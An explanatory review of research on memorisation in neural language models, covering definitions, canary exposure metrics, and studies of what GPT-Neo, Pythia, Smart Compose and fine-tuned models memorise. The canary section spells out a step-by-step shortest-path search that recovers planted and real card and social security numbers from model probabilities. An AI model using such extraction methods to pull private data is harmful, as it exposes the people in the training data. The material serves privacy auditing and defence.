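# Unintended memorisation in neural networks and the extraction of training data through black-box queries

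## What does it mean for a neural network to memorise training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Training aims for generalisation, meaning good performance on data outside the training set, but networks also memorise. A network has memorised a training example when it holds information about that example beyond what general knowledge of such data would give it. Someone who can only query the network can sometimes recover the example word for word, which researchers call extraction. Most work on the subject concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots and text-completion tools. Their training text often includes phone numbers and private correspondence as well as books and newspaper articles, so the research bears on both privacy and copyright.

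### Training, loss and overfitting

Training needs a loss function, a score for how far the network's output on an example falls from the correct one. Gradient descent lowers that score in small steps. The computer draws a batch of examples, often between 32 and 1,024 of them, calculates for each weight which direction of change would reduce the batch's average loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the standard form of the update:

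θ_new = θ_old − η × (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

Here θ denotes the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training often runs for several epochs, or full passes through the training set, so a card number that occurs once in the data can influence the weights several times. The update does not distinguish useful regularities from accidental details, so if storing a detail lowers the loss, the weights move towards storing it.

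Developers want a model to perform well on new data, so they also measure its loss on examples held out of training. A model overfits when its loss on the training data is much lower than its loss on the held-out data. *The Secret Sharer* shows a typical case in a large language model trained on a small dataset. The training loss fell throughout, while the loss on held-out text fell until epoch 16 and then began to rise.

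Many researchers used to equate memorisation with overfitting, which is measured by the gap between a model's training loss and its test loss. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject this view in *SoK*, a survey of the definitions, partly because the gap is an average and cannot identify individual memorised examples. If a model with an average loss of 3 on a million training documents comes to reproduce one hundred of them perfectly, with a loss near zero, the average falls by 0.0003, too little to notice. The training loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was only about 10% below its test loss, yet Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from it in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*.

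### How a language model assigns probabilities and writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "Mary had a little", a good model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, common as "the" is. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

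Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product over the training text. Carlini and colleagues observe that the best solution to this objective, taken literally, would be to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set.

Log-perplexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, measured in bits. If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, their product is 1/128 and the log-perplexity is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits. With a probability of 0.9 on each token, it would be about 0.6 bits. A low log-perplexity means that the model finds the text likely, which can happen for reasons other than memorisation. *The Secret Sharer* points out that any decent model of English will score "Mary had a little lamb" as more likely than "correct horse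 battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in the training data.

The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling does the same after discarding all but the k most probable tokens.

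The decoding procedure strongly affects whether a model outputs memorised text. If every correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage on every attempt. Plain sampling must draw the correct token 50 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or roughly once in 190 attempts. If instead 49 of the tokens are almost certain but the remaining one has a probability of 0.4 and another token has 0.6 at that position, greedy decoding never produces the passage, while sampling produces it about 40% of the time.

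### What an outsider can see

Black-box access means that someone can send a model inputs and see its outputs but not its weights. The user of an ordinary chatbot sees only text, while some interfaces also return the probability of each token. Those probabilities let an investigator score a given passage in a single pass through the model, without generating text, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. When an interface returns only text, the investigator has to estimate the probabilities from the continuations that the model writes, as *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) does.

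A third kind of access is permission to fine-tune the company's model, which means training it further on one's own data through the company's service. This changes the model's weights without revealing them to the customer. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken its chatbot behaviour, then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorised in its earlier training. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

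Someone who holds the weights can do all of this without limit, and can also inspect the network's internal activations and gradients. A company's input and output filters don't prevent this, because they are separate software around the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore ranks access to the weights above access to probabilities, and both above plain queries. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download.

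Papers differ on what counts as "black-box" access, which can mislead readers. Both early extraction papers, from 2018 and 2020, assume an attacker who can read token probabilities, and both call this black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes sampling probabilities as grey-box access and the ability to fine-tune as white-box. A "black-box" result may therefore require much more access than a chat window provides.

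### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained its examples through unusual prompting that amounted to misuse. The dispute was partly about where the copying takes place. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) proposed a vocabulary to settle that question in *The Files are in the Computer*.

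Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorisation in this sense is a property of the model that results from training. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user intended to obtain the copy and succeeded. A prompt can therefore reveal memorised text but cannot put it into the model, and a model may contain memorised text that no known prompt elicits. This definition is stricter than the general sense of memorisation, since a model can hold information about an example without holding a near-exact copy.

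A model's output does not show that it memorised a text if the prompt supplied that text. A capable chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

How much regurgitation happens in ordinary use depends heavily on the length of match that counts. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots everyday tasks such as writing a tutorial or a travel post. On average, 8 to 15% of the resulting text lay in stretches of at least 50 characters that also appear verbatim online. Fifty characters is only eight or ten words, though, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Only about 0.01% of the outputs contained a match of 1,000 characters. (They reserve "regurgitation" for text that an adversary extracts, and call the everyday kind "non-adversarial reproduction".)

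*Mimir* (2026) reports an audit of one small language model that measured memorisation both in ordinary use and under deliberate extraction. The model's responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts matched only two training documents for 50 tokens or more. To test deliberate extraction, the auditors used another 2,000 prompts, each the opening of a training document, and found matches of that length with 847 of the roughly 141 million documents they checked.

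Two other attacks on training data are easy to confuse with extraction. In membership inference, the attacker already has an example and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. The answer may be sensitive if, say, the training set consists of the records of patients with a particular disease. Model inversion reconstructs a likeness, which for a face-recognition system might be a blurred image of a person the system can recognise. Extraction aims to recover the example itself, so it can expose a working password or an exact card number.

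### The main definitions

Researchers have proposed several testable definitions of memorisation. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) group them by purpose into those from the study of generalisation and those from security and privacy.

*The Secret Sharer*, by Carlini and colleagues, uses the term "unintended memorisation" for cases where a trained network may reveal training data that is irrelevant to its task and does not improve its accuracy. Such data is "out of distribution", meaning that it does not follow the patterns the network is meant to learn. An example is the digits of a stranger's card number in a collection of emails. To measure unintended memorisation, the paper inserts random sequences, called canaries, into the training data.

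The 2020 study of GPT-2 introduced k-eidetic memorisation. A string is memorised in this sense if some prompt leads the model to produce it and it occurs in at most k training examples. Low values of k are the worrying ones, because they apply to strings such as a private phone number that appears on only one web page. Few people would mind a model reproducing a city's postcode, which may appear on thousands of pages.

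Discoverable extraction is a test that requires access to the training data. The tester gives the model the first part of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the second part (the suffix). According to Cooper, the field's usual minimum for a convincing match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a training example extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can get the model to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, would also require evidence that the passage is more probable than comparable text from outside the training set, and that the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

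The counterfactual definition of memorisation is based on how a model would differ if an example had been left out of its training data. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) score a document by how much more accurately models predict its tokens if they were trained on it than if they were not.

### How the definitions disagree

Zhang and colleagues scored a notice about stock options in Digital Realty Trust. The website that published it used the same template for other companies, changing little beyond the names, dates and prices. A model trained on many such notices can probably complete the boilerplate from its opening words, and a discoverable-extraction test would then count it as memorised. But the notice's counterfactual score is only 0.036, meaning that including it in training raised accuracy on its tokens by 3.6 percentage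 points, because the models could learn nearly everything in it from the other notices. By contrast, an unusual announcement from the American Jewish Congress, printed in capital letters, scored 0.65.

Switching between the two approaches can reverse the order in which strings count as memorised. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model on an artificial language and followed three strings of differing frequency. By a fixed loss threshold, which measures only how well the model reproduces a string, the most frequent string was memorised first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual measure put the rarest first, because a frequent string shares more of its structure with the rest of the data and the model can predict it fairly well without training on it.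 The exact order varied with the language, but the measures also disagreed on English, German and Chinese text.

Discoverable and extractable memorisation are much closer to each other, but tests for them still give different results. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 16,647 sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, a model with about six billion parameters. Both tests flagged 1,799 of the sequences. Another 3,211 were flagged only by the discoverable test, which gave the model the true prefix, and 618 only by the extraction attack, which used short random prompts from Wikipedia. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the discoverable test missed the 618 because it used only greedy decoding, which fails on any passage where even one token is not the model's first choice.

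The counterfactual definition is the most exact of these for a privacy question about a rare document, because it isolates what that document contributed. It also requires the most compute. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each dataset they studied, and those models had only about 112 million parameters. Nobody outside the company that built a production model can retrain it with and without a particular document, so outsiders have to infer memorisation from its outputs.

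## Can a network memorise a secret while it is still learning to generalise?

Few developers can afford to train hundreds of models to find out what one document contributed. A cheaper method is to plant a canary, a random sequence, in the training data and measure how much the trained model would help someone guess it. General knowledge of language cannot predict a random sequence, so a model that strongly favours the planted one over all the others must have memorised it. *The Secret Sharer*, by Carlini and colleagues, used this method to show that networks memorise canaries while their performance on new data is still improving.

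### An invented social security number

Their first experiment used the Penn Treebank, about 5 MB of financial news. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and trained a small LSTM with about 600,000 parameters to predict the text one character at a time. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates an internal state after each character. They stopped training where the loss on held-out text was lowest, so the network had not overfitted in the usual sense.

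When the researchers then entered "My social security number is 078-", greedy decoding supplied the other six digits. In repeated runs, the network completed the number whenever it received the first two to four digits.

A large enough network could have stored the whole dataset, including the secret. This network's parameters occupy 2.4 MB, more than the 1.7 MB of the compressed news text. Carlini and colleagues therefore quantised a trained network, rounding every parameter to one of 256 values. This shrank it to about 0.6 MB, too small to hold a full copy of the text. The loss on held-out text barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.19, and they could still extract the canary.

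### Rank and exposure

A successful completion shows that a network has memorised something, but not how strongly. To measure this, the tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in the digits at random and adds the result to the training data. R is the set of all sequences that fit the format, here 10⁹ of them. After training, the tester sorts the whole set from the most to the least probable under the model. The canary's position in that order is its rank, and its exposure, in bits, is

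exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

For nine digits, log₂|R| is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has about 20, because log₂(1,000) is about 10. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, which is the median for sequences that were never in the training data. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses someone needs if they try the candidates in the model's order.

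In one trained network, the canary 281265017 had the lowest log-perplexity of any candidate, at 14.63 bits. The next candidate, 281265117, differs from it by one digit and had a log-perplexity of 18.56 bits, which makes it about 15 times less probable. The next few candidates were also near copies of the canary.

Exposure depends on the size of R, so scores from different formats are not comparable. Twenty bits is the maximum for a six-digit code and means that it ranks first, but a nine-digit number with the same score ranks about thousandth.

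Scoring a billion candidates is slow, and scoring every candidate for a longer secret is impractical, so Carlini and colleagues estimate exposure in two ways. The first is to score a random sample. If 125 out of 1,000 random candidates are at least as probable as the canary, the estimate is −log₂(0.125), or 3 bits. Sampling fails for strongly memorised canaries, because a sample of a million will probably contain none of the few candidates that rank above a canary near the top of a billion.

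The other way is to fit a smooth curve to the log-perplexities of the sampled candidates and calculate how much of the curve lies below the canary's score. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. A statistical test on a million candidates found no significant mismatch, but such tests are weak in the extreme tail, which this estimate depends on. The curve continues past the best real candidate, so estimates can exceed the true maximum of 29.9 bits. Above that maximum, a higher estimate means that the canary leads by a wider margin.

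### The shortest-path search

A canary can rank first and still never appear in ordinary output. In the example above, the canary begins with 2, but the network's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding gets the first digit wrong. Trying every candidate would find the canary, but nine digits require a billion queries. For 16-digit card numbers, Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would take 4,100 years on a single commodity graphics processor.

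Their faster method adapts Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the shortest route between two points on a map. It keeps a list of partial sequences, each with a cost in bits:

1. Put the empty sequence on the list, at a cost of 0.
2. Take the cheapest sequence off the list.
3. If it is complete, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, query the model for the probability of each possible next digit. Put every extended sequence on the list, at the old cost plus −log₂ of that probability.
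5. Go back to step 2.

Adding a digit never lowers a sequence's log-perplexity, so once a complete sequence has the lowest log-perplexity on the list, no unfinished sequence can end up with a lower one.

Suppose the secret is the three-digit code 281, and the model gives a first digit of 0 a probability of 0.5 (1 bit), 2 a probability of 0.25 (2 bits), and the others about 0.03 each (5 bits). After 0, all digits are equally likely, so every two-digit start beginning with 0 totals about 4.3 bits. After 2, the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 at each step, adding only 0.15 bits per digit. The search extends 0 first, but the results all have higher totals than 2, so it extends 2 next and reaches 281 at 2.3 bits. This takes four queries, whereas enumeration would check a thousand codes.

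The search needs fewer queries than enumeration because it skips unlikely branches. With the nine-digit canary above, it extends only partial numbers whose negative log-probability is below 14.63 bits, or whose probability is above about 1 in 25,000. The probabilities of all partial numbers of a given length add up to at most 1, so no more than about 25,000 of each length can qualify. The limit is lower for the shortest lengths, because there are only ten one-digit starts, a hundred two-digit starts and so on. Adding up the lengths from zero to eight digits gives a limit of about 112,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues needed about 10⁵ queries on a network of this kind, compared with 10⁹ for enumeration, and about 10⁴ on others whose exposure was above 30.

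They then trained many networks to the same accuracy, varying the training regime and the number of insertions, and tried to extract a nine-digit canary from each. Extraction always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Because the search is designed to return whichever candidate ranks first, it should succeed only when the canary has rank 1. The experiment therefore mainly tests the fitted curve, and it shows that the exposure estimates were accurate to within a few bits near the threshold for extraction.

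### When memorisation happens during training

Carlini and colleagues tracked memorisation during training by putting the canary near the start of the data, switching off shuffling and estimating exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped each time the network trained on the batch containing the canary, then gradually fell over the other batches until the next epoch. It was already 3 bits after one epoch and reached 8 bits after three. An exposure of 8 bits cuts the expected number of guesses more than a hundredfold.

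Another run used only 5% of the news text so that the network would soon overfit. Test loss fell until epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure climbed until epoch 10, when the canary reached rank 1, and then declined slightly even though the training loss was still falling. The network therefore memorised the canary while it was still learning to predict new text. If overfitting had caused the memorisation, exposure should have risen most after epoch 10. Average losses do not reveal the memorisation, because one short sentence in 5 MB of news has almost no effect on them.

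### Attempts to prevent it

Since overfitting was not the cause, the usual remedies for overfitting did little. Weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, reduced overfitting on the 5% sample but did not change exposure. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Carlini and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates and found no significant reduction in memorisation, while rates above 30% made the networks less accurate. Quantisation, as described above, left the canary extractable.

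The researchers also tried to find and remove secrets automatically by training two models on separate halves of a dataset and deleting the sentences on which the models disagreed. This missed some secrets, and it cannot work when the same secret occurs in both halves. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can change the model, was the only defence in the paper that eliminated memorisation.

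Some ordinary training choices did affect memorisation. LSTMs with 200 units per layer had an average exposure of 9 bits when they trained on batches of 16 examples and 32.5 bits with batches of 128, although their test losses were similar. But small batches slow training. Among versions of a larger word-level model of Wikipedia text, the most accurate memorised its canary, a string of eight random words inserted five times, well enough for extraction. Other versions were nearly as accurate and memorised less. A developer who measures exposure can therefore sometimes reduce memorisation by changing the training settings, with little loss of accuracy.

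All the types of network tested showed some memorisation. Recurrent networks with about 620,000 parameters reached an exposure of 35 to 38 bits. Convolutional networks of the same size, which were less accurate, reached 18 to 24 bits.

### Translation, the Enron emails and Smart Compose

Carlini and colleagues found the same effect in an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. They added a sentence containing a random social security number, together with its translation, to the training data. Adding this pair once gave the number an exposure of about 10 bits, and adding it four times was enough for the model to memorise the number completely.

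Artificial canaries might be unusually easy to memorise, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. A US regulator had published several hundred thousand emails from the energy company Enron during an investigation, and some contained social security or credit card numbers. The researchers trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent such a number, again stopping at the lowest held-out loss. Within hours, the shortest-path search recovered two card numbers and one social security number out of ten secrets. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36 bits. Even 36 bits is too low to extract a card number, because sixteen digits have about 2^53 possible combinations.

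The search would be an unrealistic attack on a deployed product, because the attacker must know the format of the secret and the words around it, and must also see the model's probabilities. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real services usually return only the most likely output.

Their largest test was on Smart Compose, a commercial model that suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail and was trained on the emails of millions of people. They inserted canaries made of random words into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times. Canaries that occurred once in about a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 insertions raised exposure to only 10 bits, which ranks the canary in the top thousandth of possible phrases, far too low for the search to find it. The maximum exposure for three random words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be about 47 bits.

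Carlini and colleagues attribute the low figure to the amount of training data, since the model is trained on any one canary much less often than a small network that makes many passes over the same text. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Gmail Smart Compose* that the English data contained about 8 billion messages. Before training, Google also replaced rare words, personal names, phone numbers and email addresses with special tokens, so many real secrets never reached the model.

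### Does the result hold for transformers?

Experiments on small recurrent networks do not establish what happens in current language models, which use a different architecture, the transformer, and train on far more text, where a passage may appear only once. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the training data of transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that models memorise the same text less strongly when the corpus is larger, and can forget text that appears only early in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted canaries in the training data of a model with a billion parameters and found that leakage depended on the canary's design as well as its frequency.

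In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between memorisation and overfitting in transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured memorisation as the share of positions in the training text at which the model's most probable next token was correct, and dated overfitting from the first epoch in which performance on held-out text got worse. By this measure, the models had already memorised part of the training text before overfitting began, and the larger models had generally memorised more. The 355-million-parameter model learned nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, which is a concern because private details are mostly names and numbers.

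Unlike a canary test, the measure used by Tirumala and colleagues also counts tokens that a model predicts correctly just from knowing English. Larger models predict unseen text better, so some of what the measure counts as memorisation before overfitting is really generalisation.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied Pythia, a family of open-weight models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They compared passages that the finished models reproduce exactly, 32 tokens at a time, with passages that occur about as often but that the models do not reproduce. In the one-billion-parameter model, the losses on the two groups diverged within the first 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than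 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost double the figure for the comparison group.

The model's score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same step. Much of the memorisation therefore happened while the model was still learning grammar, or earlier. The sample had only 64 memorised passages and 64 for comparison. These were natural text rather than random strings, so some may be easier to learn. The study also contradicts Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise faster, though it supports their finding that larger models forget less.

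### Canaries in fine-tuning

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, repeated the canary experiment on current models during supervised fine-tuning. In this later stage of training, a capable model learns from prompts paired with the desired responses, and only the response counts towards the loss. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to classify customers' questions to a bank. They gave 64 of the examples an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code, which the response had to include.

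The model memorised the canaries' codes while getting much better at its task. Fine-tuning without canaries raised accuracy on new questions from 56.1% to 93.1%, and the runs with canaries reached similar levels. When the prompts had the code blacked out, median exposure was about 4 bits after four appearances and 9 after eight. After sixteen it reached the maximum of 13.3 bits, meaning the correct code ranked first among all 10,000.

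When the training prompts also included the code, median exposure after 64 appearances was only 1.2 bits, hardly above the level for codes the model had never seen. The model had learned to copy the code from the prompt instead of associating it with the customer. When the researchers put a different code in the prompt, the model copied that one every time.

Exposure also depended on when canaries appeared in training. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, while those that appeared eight times in the last fifth reached the maximum. When the learning rate fell during training, as it often does in practice, the median was higher for early appearances (8.8 bits) than for late ones (1.3 bits). The other canaries in the training data also affected exposure. Canaries that appeared four times had a median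 exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared up to 64 times. The runs with these more frequent canaries also contained more canary examples in total, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The exact format of a canary affects the result in fine-tuning, although *The Secret Sharer* reported that it makes little difference. A developer who plants canaries with the code visible in the prompt could measure almost no exposure and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and to report when in training the canaries appeared. They caution that their results come from short artificial codes and do not measure how often a model would leak real private records.

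## Which training examples are memorised, and where does the network keep them?

Canary tests measure how well a model memorises strings that a researcher made up. To learn which ordinary passages it memorises, researchers need the real training set and a test fast enough to run on many thousands of passages. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four open-weight models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the largest of which is also known as GPT-J. All four were trained on The Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of books, web pages and computer code.

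### Size, repetition and prompt length

The researchers tested for discoverable extraction with greedy decoding, and counted a passage as extractable only if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Testing all of The Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so they used a sample. Because a purely random sample would contain hardly any text that occurs hundreds of times, they drew 1,000 sequences from each of many frequency bands, such as 6 to 8 occurrences or 724 to 861, and repeated this for ten sequence lengths.

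In this sample, the share of extractable passages rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of occurrences and of the prompt's length:

share extracted ≈ a + b × log₁₀(x)

For model size, b was 19 percentage points, so a model ten times larger reproduced 19 points more of the sample, and doubling the size added about 6. The line fits almost perfectly, but it is based on only four models and must flatten eventually because a share cannot exceed 100%. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so larger models can also store more.

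The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the training data, and the share they reproduced rose steadily up to about 900 occurrences. Longer prompts also extracted more text. The same 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one, so an auditor who uses short prompts will miss much of what a model has memorised.

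Any competent model can complete some passages without having seen them, such as number sequences and stock phrases. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly better than small ones, which suggests that larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages because they had memorised more.

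These percentages come from a sample with far more repeated text than the whole dataset. To estimate how much of the dataset is extractable, the researchers also drew sequences from it uniformly at random. Given all but the last 50 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, GPT-J produced the ending 7% of the time and the largest GPT-2 model 2% of the time. From such results, they estimated that at least 1% of The Pile is extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2.

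That 1% does not necessarily hold for other models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* also reports tests on the OPT models, whose training data had been deduplicated and only partly overlapped with The Pile. The same trends appeared, but the effect was orders of magnitude smaller. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. The researchers could not tell whether careful curation or the different mix of data was responsible. The training task also matters. A 3-billion-parameter version of T5, which learns by filling in deleted words, memorised 3.5% of the sequences that occurred 100 times in its data, while the comparable GPT-Neo model memorised 53.6%.

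### Controlled insertions

Passages that occur often also differ from rare ones in other ways, so a study of existing data can mislead about the effect of repetition. In the T5 tests, sequences with 138 to 158 occurrences were memorised more often than those with 159 to 196. The researchers found that most of the sequences in the less frequent group consisted of blank space.

In the Hubble project, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising how often each text appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of even the smaller corpus. Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the larger model memorised texts after fewer copies. Because each copy has less effect in a larger corpus, memorisation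 depends more on a text's frequency in the corpus than on its raw number of copies.

The number of copies needed to detect memorisation depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, the loss showed a clear effect after 4 copies, but verbatim recitation showed none until 16. After 16 copies of a biography, an attacker could infer a missing detail almost every time when the prompt supplied most of the other details, but much less often when it gave only the person's name. Results for some kinds of detail, including occupations and email addresses, also differed from those for others in the same biography.

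Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise passages from popular books more easily, because other web pages discuss those books. They found no noticeable difference at 1 billion parameters and only a slight one at 8 billion.

### Near-copies

Counting exact copies misses text that occurs in slightly different versions. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies contribute to memorisation. They wrote 100-token canaries and tossed a coin to decide whether to add each one, along with altered copies, to the data used to further train four small open-weight models. They then used a membership inference attack to try to distinguish the included canaries from the others.

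They worked out how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful and divided by the number of near-copies. The result, ρ, is the fraction of an exact copy that one near-copy is worth. If ρ is 0.65, two near-copies do more than one exact copy. For the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, the values were as follows:

| Change made to each copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 |
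| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase written by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase written by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. A copy made nonsensical by 15 random tokens still had a ρ of 0.43 and so contributed more than any paraphrase. The paraphrases that did contribute reused more of the original's phrases.

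In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and an attacker could still recover the personal details. When the training data contained many copies or paraphrases of each biography and the attacker had only a name, the attack worked better on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than on the one trained on exact copies. Paraphrasing seems to protect the exact wording much better than the facts.

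Near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Wikipedia's articles on French communes are a typical source because they follow one template and differ only in the name and a few facts. The researchers estimated these counts from 5% of the dataset. They deliberately chose heavily repeated text, so most passages will have far fewer near-copies.

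In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found the same problem in the Pile, where almost 30% of repeated sequences also have a near-copy that differs by at most four tokens. Some of the effect that the GPT-Neo study attributes to exact repetition must therefore come from near-copies it did not count. Deleting only exact duplicates will leave many of these near-copies in place.

### Early and late examples

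Six of the Hubble models, each with a billion parameters, received the inserted texts during only part of their training. The model that received all the copies in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, but the one that received them all in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that received them spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

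That advice may not suit every training run. In fine-tuning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, early canaries were memorised more strongly than later ones when the learning rate fell during training, because the later updates were smaller. A developer would need to know how the learning rate changes before relying on the order of the data.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

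A passage can pass an extraction test for several reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined passages from The Pile for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, produce the next 32 exactly. They sorted them by simple rules:

- **Recitation** covers text with at least six duplicates in the corpus. Software licences, religious texts and web-page boilerplate are typical.
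- **Reconstruction** covers text that follows an obvious template, either repeating a phrase or counting upwards. A model can complete such a passage even if it never saw it.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, which in principle means text that the model saw only a few times.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised passages in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in the one with 12 billion. Its share also rose during the largest model's training.

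This growth would be bad for privacy if it meant that larger models memorise more rare text, but much of the text may not be rare in effect. Recollection covers whatever the other categories leave out, and much of the prose in it is legal or liturgical. Such text tends to circulate in many slightly different versions, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models are memorising the small differences between them. If so, the mosaic-memory results imply that much of this text was effectively repeated many times.

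Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by examining memorised sequences that were rare in the training data. Of the memorised sequences they sampled from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. Just over half of the remaining 6% were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were variants of more common texts, or number sequences and similar patterns. A checkpoint saved before the model had seen one of these rare sequences could sometimes already complete it.

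Huang and colleagues then directly tested the effect of a single exposure. They put a new passage into one batch, continued training for 200 steps and checked every 10 steps how much of it the model could recite. With 128 examples in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited 12 tokens on average at its best, compared with about 5 for shuffled text. Larger batches gave shorter recitations, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. They conclude that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage verbatim after seeing it once.

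Even a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the question sets in the Hubble models trained on the smaller corpus. The single-exposure experiment also used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Carlini and colleagues expected much larger models to memorise many sequences that appear only a few times in the training data.

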